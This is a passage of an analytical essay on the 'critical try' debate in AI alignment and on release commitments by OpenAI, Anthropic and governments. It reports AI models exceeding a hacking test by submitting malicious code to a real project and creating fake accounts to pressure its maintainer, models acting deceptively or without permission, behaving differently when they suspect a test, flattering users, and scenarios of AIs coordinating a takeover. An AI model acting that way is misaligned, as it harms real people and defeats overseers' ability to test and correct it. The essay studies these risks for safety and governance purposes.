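Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano agrees that there will be a critical try. His complaint is that Yudkowsky often slides from there to the claim that researchers can learn nothing about alignment beforehand. He gives several reasons to expect that they can:

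- Developers keep training their systems as intelligence rises, so no safety method has to survive one drastic leap.
- Researchers can study deception deliberately in systems that are too weak to be dangerous.
- AI that can double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up research on alignment.

Christiano also concedes that engineers usually solve hard problems because their failures force them to, but that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. Nothing would then force them to solve it until it was too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not so much harder for science.

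In 2024 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, tried to clarify the term in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if it were poisoned you would die and could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely, so a critical try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough, as they did for the Moon landing.

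Carlsmith defines the critical try as the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He distinguishes four versions:

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | How people might avoid the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Several AIs working together | They all try, and coordinate | Rely less on AIs to police other AIs, and block their means of coordinating |
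| Several AIs acting separately within a short time | Many seek power at once, for example during a war | Very hard to avoid, since blocking coordination is not enough |
| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | Many seek power, and people fail to correct them one by one | Easier, because people have time to notice and respond |

The table weakens the idea of a single dramatic moment. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over, which would remove the most familiar version of the critical try. He is less hopeful about removing the versions that involve several AIs. Yudkowsky argues that if AIs police each other, the whole scheme has to work the first time.

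In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky denies ever having said that developers can learn nothing from earlier systems. The question is whether they can learn enough. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and had spent years preparing, but still lost Mars Observer. AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood valves and fuel.

That answer is fair on the narrow point, but his examples can't settle the wider one. He chose them because they failed, and the Apollo engineers had some of the same disadvantages. The cases show that good preparation can fall short, but not how often it does.

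Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky's defenders had accused of misreading Yudkowsky, replied in a comment on the essay that the disagreement is quantitative. He expects some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and expects work on weaker systems to change that chance substantially. He said the essay gave him no reason to revise his estimate of how much that work would change it.

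Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object more broadly that the book offers little evidence for its conclusion. This is a real difficulty, because if the decisive conditions arise only after the point of no return, no earlier observation can fully confirm or refute the theory. But OpenAI's confidence that lessons will carry across that point cannot be fully tested beforehand either, so the difficulty does not favour either side.

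### How much smaller steps help

In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that a try is "first" to the extent that it differs from earlier ones and "critical" if failure would be unacceptable. Sending new astronauts up in a type of capsule that has already made ten safe trips is hardly a first try, whereas the first rocket to reach orbit clearly was. Developers can therefore make a dangerous step less of a first try by testing under very similar conditions, or less critical by adding safeguards that would contain a failure.

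Small releases help mainly by making neighbouring models more alike. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that the methods that aligned GPT-3 do not have to work on GPT-5.4, because OpenAI only has to handle the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then the next change.

Another calculation with invented numbers shows when this helps. Suppose a single large jump to a dangerous system would end in disaster half the time. If a developer takes ten smaller steps instead, and a failure at any of them would be final, the small steps are safer only if each fails less than 6.7% of the time, since 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067. But failures in the early steps are recoverable. If only the last two steps come after the point of no return, the small steps are safer as long as each of those two fails less than 29% of the time. Most of the benefit of small steps therefore comes from taking them early and learning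 from the failures.

Kokotajlo expects more than one critical step because each generation of AI will help build and test the next. If two steps each have a one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 56%. He also accounted for the pressure to race, and put the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies proceed with their current plans.

### Whether lessons carry over

Some lessons clearly pass from one model to the next. A December 2025 UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the time expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between successive generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system. OpenAI also turned the failures of its long-running internal model into new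 tests. After GPT-4o's flattery, it promised to treat deception as a reason not to launch, and it later blocked GPT-6.1 Astra partly for deception.

A more serious incident in July 2026 is harder to interpret. The UK's AISI was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

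Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

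In response to this near miss, AISI stopped turning on internet access by default and strengthened the isolation of its tests. Newer models also behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or a better ability to recognise tests. Better training would mean that the lesson carried over to the newer models, but if they are recognising tests, they may only have become harder to test.

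Yudkowsky and Soares predicted this sort of trouble in "Will there be warning shots?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people are not prepared to take full advantage of a near miss, because nobody can do a detailed failure analysis of an AI's mind. Investigators could trace the Challenger disaster to a cold rubber ring, but after the AISI incident, two capable organisations investigated for weeks and still differed on why later models improved.

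AI models' recognition of tests is the most direct evidence on whether conditions differ before and after the critical point. A rocket doesn't try to work out whether it is on a test stand, as Kokotajlo notes, but AI models increasingly do. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

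*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figure for the share of test transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

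Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model behaves perfectly in all of them. By the rule of three, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, and would misbehave only when it did not suspect a test, just 40 of the tests are informative and the upper bound rises to 7.5%. Those 40 may also be unusual cases.

A test can still be informative when the model suspects it is being tested. A model that suspected a test just as often during ordinary work would probably behave similarly in both, and the Mythos 5 incident shows that models do mistake real situations for tests. The important measure is therefore the difference between how often a model suspects a test during tests and how often it does during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when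 the model seems to believe the situation isn't real. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves less weight.

The evidence favours OpenAI on known faults and on safeguards against misuse, where developers have applied lessons from one model to the next. It favours Yudkowsky on what a model would do if it believed it could get away with misbehaving. Developers would most need to know this before a critical try, but tests measure it badly and may be getting worse at it.

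### Who may take the risk

Even a developer that judged these odds perfectly would be taking the chance on behalf of everyone else. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), written the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and the driver, unlike AI developers, at least asks first.

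Häggström grants that a released model may do far more good than saving five minutes. But the possible loss is vastly larger, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. He also accepts that medicine's rule of informed consent does not transfer easily, since giving everyone a veto would stop every large engineering project. He instead asks for a democratic decision by an informed electorate, in elections where AI risk is a central issue.

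The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might also save people from other dangers. Häggström points out that the risk accumulates if a company applies such a limit to each release separately. At 2% each, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 35 releases. This calculation overstates the danger if the risks are not independent, since a model that differs little from a harmless one is probably harmless too. Even so, a limit on risk does little unless it covers the whole series of releases, including those of rival companies.

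Precommitment alone does not resolve Häggström's complaint about consent, because a company that writes, interprets and can amend its own rule still has not asked for anyone else's consent.

### Which release would be the critical one

The dispute becomes more tractable if we separate three claims that people often run together.

Not every release is one-shot, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it is. OpenAI, for example, reversed the GPT-4o update within days. Under a rule that treated every update like the Challenger launch, developers would also lose the early, recoverable failures they learn most from.

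*Some release is one-shot.* Yudkowsky, Christiano and Kokotajlo all accept a version of this, and OpenAI's word "minimize" is compatible with it. If it is true, the case for precommitment is very strong at that release, and a clean record from earlier releases offers little reassurance. There is also little reason to expect calm judgment on the day. In several wargames that Kokotajlo's group ran, AI systems warned their company's chief executive that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time, and the chief executives overruled them for fear of rivals. These were exercises with no real company at stake, but the exchanges resemble the one before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

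Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should be pushing the frontier at all, which amounts to a commitment to stop well before the critical try. This is stronger than a rule about releases, which would not cover a critical step that happened during internal use.

Carlsmith says that we won't necessarily know when a critical try is happening. Häggström concludes that the sane approach is to assume it is happening now. Taken literally, that would mean stopping every release. A less drastic reading is that extra checks should apply to many releases that will turn out not to have needed them.

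Suppose that one of the next 50 releases is critical, with a 10% chance of a loss of 1,000, and that a demanding check would halve that chance. The check then saves 50 on average. If it costs 0.2 per release, a tenth of the benefit in the earlier examples, checking all 50 costs 10. A company that could narrow the candidates to five would spend 1 and save 9. But if it left out the critical release, it would lose the average saving of 50. Narrowing is worthwhile only if the chance of that mistake is below 18%, or below 1.8% if the loss were 10,000. All of this assumes that the check works, but it may fail on a model that can recognise it.

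## Which commitments suit a release made in many steps

A company that releases a model in steps can make commitments at any step, and those commitments can cover different things. OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments have tried or proposed four main kinds.

| Commitment | What it settles in advance | Why pressure has less hold on it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold checked before each release | Which abilities call for safeguards or a halt | The team argues only about whether a model has reached the level, not about whether the level matters | The company judges the result itself, or nobody listed the danger |
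| Reports at fixed intervals | When the company must explain its risks | Nobody has to raise an alarm to start a review | Many releases pass between reports, and a bad report need not stop anything |
| Written conditions for widening or withdrawing access | What evidence changes the number of users | The default response exists before trouble starts | The condition measures the wrong thing, or the team loosens it |
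| A veto held outside the company | Who has the last word | The holder gains nothing from the launch | The holder knows less than the company, or needs proof that comes too late |

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only very large harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it also expects the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework would therefore exclude GPT-4o's flattery, and is aimed at dangers that withdrawing a model would not fix, where the argument for advance rules is strongest.

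OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated risks from Low to Critical, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the top two levels, High and Critical. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach Critical, for its hacking ability.

| | December 2023 version | April 2025 version | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical hacking ability | Without human help, builds working attacks on unknown flaws in all software projects, or carries out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal | The first test now requires only "many" well-defended critical systems | Judged that Astra met the threshold |
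| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused work that fell short of stricter security controls and continued the rest |
| Release | Only if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to Medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Released it, with the most advanced hacking abilities restricted |

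On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical ability, a conclusion its staff had reached the night before. OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September and released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold had an effect. OpenAI reported delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. When testers used jailbreaks to try to get prohibited hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But some of the summer's pauses were a response to the break-in itself, so it is hard to tell how much effect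 the threshold had on its own.

Whether OpenAI kept its 2025 promise depends on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading, all work on Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. On a looser one, the stricter controls it imposed in August were that standard, and only work that fell short of them had to stop. In its September post, OpenAI says the safeguards must stop malicious users and catch unauthorised actions by the model itself. But it gives no score that would have counted as failing, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% passed by a wide margin.

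In 2025, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Its 1 September post still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version, which suggests that OpenAI had not yet updated it.

The 2023 rule for releases would have been harder to meet. To bring the remaining risk down to Medium, OpenAI would have had to argue that Astra, with its safeguards, did little more than save an attacker time. It might have succeeded, since the 2023 version accepted limiting a model to trusted users as a safeguard, and OpenAI did limit the most dangerous abilities that way. But OpenAI had dropped the Medium level in 2025, so it no longer had to make the argument.

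The early warning also came later than OpenAI had planned. In one example in the 2023 version, staff forecast Critical hacking ability six months ahead and stop training until safeguards are ready. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the first public warning.

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the second version when it appeared. Its *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the first but underspecified, because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. That gap mattered in September 2026, when the decision depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk, and OpenAI's leaders made that judgment themselves. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and a board committee oversees the decision, but the 2023 version specified that the group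 could not "filibuster".

The threshold also did not cover how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the system card reported that this had declined substantially. The 2025 framework requires the case for a model's safeguards to hold up against any ability to undermine them, but it sets no level of decline that would block a release.

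### Reports at fixed intervals

A scheduled report is due whether or not anybody is worried, while a threshold only matters if somebody finds that a model has crossed it. In 2023 OpenAI planned a monthly risk report to its leaders and board, and the EU's Code of Practice requires one at least every six months for the most capable models. If a developer made a release every week or two, a six-month report would cover 13 to 26 releases. Such a report is well suited to finding slow drift but would rarely stop a particular launch.

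Anthropic now relies more on reports than it used to. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as explaining that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going. Anthropic still publishes periodic reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers its safeguards adequate, including one released in redacted form in August.

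METR reviewed the part of that report on misaligned models. It agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The scheduled report gave outsiders something definite to criticise, but the arrangement does not oblige Anthropic to stop if the criticism is right.

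Kaplan's reasoning is strongest for misuse, because an attacker who can't use one company's model can use another's. It is weaker if the danger is the model's own behaviour. Suppose three companies each run an independent 5% risk of a disaster caused by a misaligned model. The chance of at least one disaster is about 14%, and it falls to about 10% if one company stops and the other two continue.

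One possible answer is that the company that stops might have been the safest of the three. Roger Dearnaley gives an example in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with another company in the lead, Anthropic would lower the odds by stopping alone and losing the lead. But every company can make this calculation and assign itself the 80%.

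Critics have treated the change as a broken promise. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision, as The Next Web reported. Qi reads the decision as evidence that voluntary commitments unravel under competition. Anthropic did at least announce the change in a published revision. But it gave competition as the reason, and the promise needed to withstand competitive pressure, which was already obvious when Anthropic made the promise.

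### Conditions for widening and withdrawing access

Companies have written less about what they will do after a release than before one. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises that if it finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It does not promise to restrict the model in the meantime.

OpenAI does have an automatic trigger for single tasks. Classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it, and can halt a task that seems to go beyond what the user authorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then review the action before the model continues. In the API, the task stops. No manager has to choose between stopping the model and keeping a customer happy, the choice X's managers got wrong with Grok.

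The trigger's effectiveness depends on its settings, though. OpenAI warned that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and planned to keep adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. False alarms that delay customers create pressure to loosen the trigger, while an unauthorised action that it misses may go unnoticed. Requiring every new setting to catch a fixed set of test cases would make such loosening visible.

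Conditions for widening access are mostly as vague. Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra would go to selected organisations first and to paying customers "in the coming days", a timeframe with no stated condition. As with the stopping rules for previews, a useful condition would name the measure, the required score, the people who check it and anyone who may waive it. For example, a company might expand access from 20 customers to 2,000 only after two scheduled reviews without a confirmed serious incident, and return to the original 20 as soon as one occurred.

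Companies also need to practise reversing a release. In 2023 OpenAI said its advisory group would call for safety drills at least once a year, to rehearse emergencies and test its responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". Such drills could raise *d*, the chance that a developer notices a danger and acts on it, by showing staff who can switch a model off and what would break if they did.

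### Anthropic's delays, and the doubts nobody announces

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei disclosed that it had delayed work at three different points:

- It put off pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, in order to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.
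- It limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Press accounts differ on which of these delays lasted six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the figure to a public release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, applied it to training. The training account is correct. In the passage of the essay that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that the pretraining of Anthropic's next model slipped from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The passage Johnson quotes about the other two delays gives no length for either.

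In these cases, discretion worked without a rule. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

However, the delay to pretraining is a weak test of go fever because it came before training had started, when no customer was waiting for the model and nobody had spent months building it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause, but neither commenter can check. Investors did not punish the company either, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after its stock-market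 debut. The pause in general release is a better test because it held back products that Anthropic could have sold.

The larger problem is that the public mostly sees the delays that companies choose to announce. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and then announced these three delays. That makes six cases in 2026. The public record would look the same whether staff raised serious doubts ten times that year and managers listened to most of them, or sixty times and managers listened to one in ten.

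A few cases of companies overruling internal doubts have become public. OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update although some testers felt something was off. Qi cites reports that in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat ChatGPT on major benchmarks, OpenAI managers overruled employees who asked for more time. The evidence supports the claim that discretion sometimes withstands pressure, but nobody outside the companies can say how often. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

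Companies could supply the missing number by logging every serious objection to a release and the decision that followed. Even a complete log would give only a rough answer at first, since 6 holds out of 10 objections are compatible with a true hold rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Outsiders would also have to trust the log. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that outside evaluators with employee-like access should verify whether companies keep their safety commitments, as supervisors do inside some banks. Those evaluators would be well suited to counting overruled objections.

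### How a fixed rule can backfire

Stricter rules would help if discretion is unreliable, but a strict rule may fit the next model badly. Under the first half of OpenAI's 2023 definition, a model had to find exploitable flaws across "all software projects" to count as Critical. OpenAI described Astra as able to do so in many well-protected systems, so it might not have counted as Critical under that wording. The 2025 revision made this part of the rule stricter and more sensible, but the freedom to revise also let OpenAI drop the Medium limit on releases. A company could keep most of the benefit of revising its rules by letting stricter changes take effect at once and making looser ones wait several months, so that nobody could relax a rule for a model that was nearly ready.

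Qi describes a different problem, in which a rule makes companies behave worse. The paper models two companies that each start developing an AI system at the same time. Each system improves with more work, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better system does less harm. The first company to release takes most of the market. Both would gain if both waited, but each can gain by releasing just before the other, so both release early.

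In the paper's main example, the leader takes 70% of the market, quality after time *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*t*), and harm is the square of how far quality falls short of 1. The companies release at *t* = 0.38, although the best time for society would be *t* = 2.64.

Now suppose a regulator makes each company wait for a fixed period between declaring its system finished and releasing it, and bars further development during the wait. Neither company wants to lose its place, so both declare earlier by the length of the wait. They release on the same date as before, but the systems are less finished. With a wait of 0.19, quality at release falls from 0.32 to 0.17, and the harm rises by almost half, from 0.47 to 0.68.

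Qi explains that this result holds only if developers cannot change the system during the wait, competition is intense, and the advantage of being first comes from declaring early. If developers can keep working, the delay improves what they release.

Frontier models often don't meet the first condition. According to Altman, OpenAI made many changes to GPT-5.6 while officials were reviewing it. The waiting periods that Amodei proposes would restrict how a company uses a model but let work on it continue. If a model can change during testing, however, testers may approve a version that the company never ships. A sensible rule would let the developer fix what the testers find and require it to repeat any tests that the fix might affect.

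The assumption that better systems are always safer is a more serious limitation. Astra needed extra safeguards because it had become so good at hacking. If further development adds dangerous ability faster than it adds safety, freezing a system early could reduce harm. The basic model also leaves out anything testers learn during a delay, though Qi accepts that a delay might be worthwhile if it weeds out bad systems.

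The paper is still a useful warning to anyone drafting a waiting period. In its example, social welfare is −0.59 with no rule and −1.14 with the mandatory delay. A minimum quality standard, set at the right level, raises it to 0.705, because a company gains nothing by rushing out a system it is not allowed to sell. Somebody has to be able to define that standard, however, and Qi notes that the EU has repeatedly been late in writing its own.

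A joint promise to wait scores 0.702, almost as much. It works only if each company can see the other break it and can respond. Otherwise both ignore it, which is close to the reason Kaplan gave for dropping Anthropic's promise.

### A veto outside the company

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Qi reports that regulators had approved thousands of algorithm filings by October 2025. A government can therefore run such a system at scale, but the number of approvals doesn't tell us whether its checks would catch the dangers in OpenAI's framework.

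The United States has so far chosen outside inspection without a veto. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Amodei describes the accord as calling for steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators inside companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can launch even if its auditors object.

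Amodei wants a law that goes further. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block "the training or deployment" of models that crossed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei also writes of "internal deployment", so a law in those terms could cover staff use as well as public release, though its drafters would need to say so. Johnson reports that he also considered limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but preferred blocking because it rewards companies for improving their safeguards. A federal centre would decide when to impose a pause.

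An earlier bill that Anthropic drafted was much narrower. Neely (2026) explains in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that, under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Neely welcomes a test that a court can enforce, but points out that a company drafting its own regulation tends to set requirements it can meet.

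The figures are low compared with the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's framework, but the word "imminent" probably matters more. Like Thiokol's engineers, the government would have to prove that a disaster was close, and the company would hold most of the evidence. Under the November proposal, the company would have the burden of proof, because crossing a threshold alone would stop it until its safeguards improved.

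A veto also protects people outside the company, who would bear much of the harm, while a company's promises to itself may not. Legal liability also gives them some protection. Amodei opposes weakening it and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees but does not think liability is enough. A company can pay for a limited harm afterwards, but no court could make it pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceeded everything it owned.

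Whether Congress will pass such a law is uncertain. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled, and that Democrats may still face White House resistance after they take control of both houses in January.

### One threshold for every company

A threshold that binds all the leading companies would answer Kaplan's objection to pausing alone. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Under the plan, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits would move as confidence grew. The first check would concern how well people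 can monitor a model. OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this had hurt its competitive position.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a one-in-five probability has a perplexity of 5, and better models score lower. Any company can calculate perplexity with little compute and without judging what counts as dangerous.

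Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was deceptive and acted without permission, and a perplexity score would not have revealed either fault.

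Perplexity would therefore work best as one of several measures, any of which could trigger the check on monitoring. The check is harder to write. OpenAI has not said where the first limit would fall, what evidence would pass the check, who would review that evidence, or who could order a pause. Without an outside reviewer, each company would judge its own safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra.

The companies may also need government support to make the agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult and will require it. He estimates that American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an agreement among American developers alone could hold for about that long before Kaplan's objection applied again.
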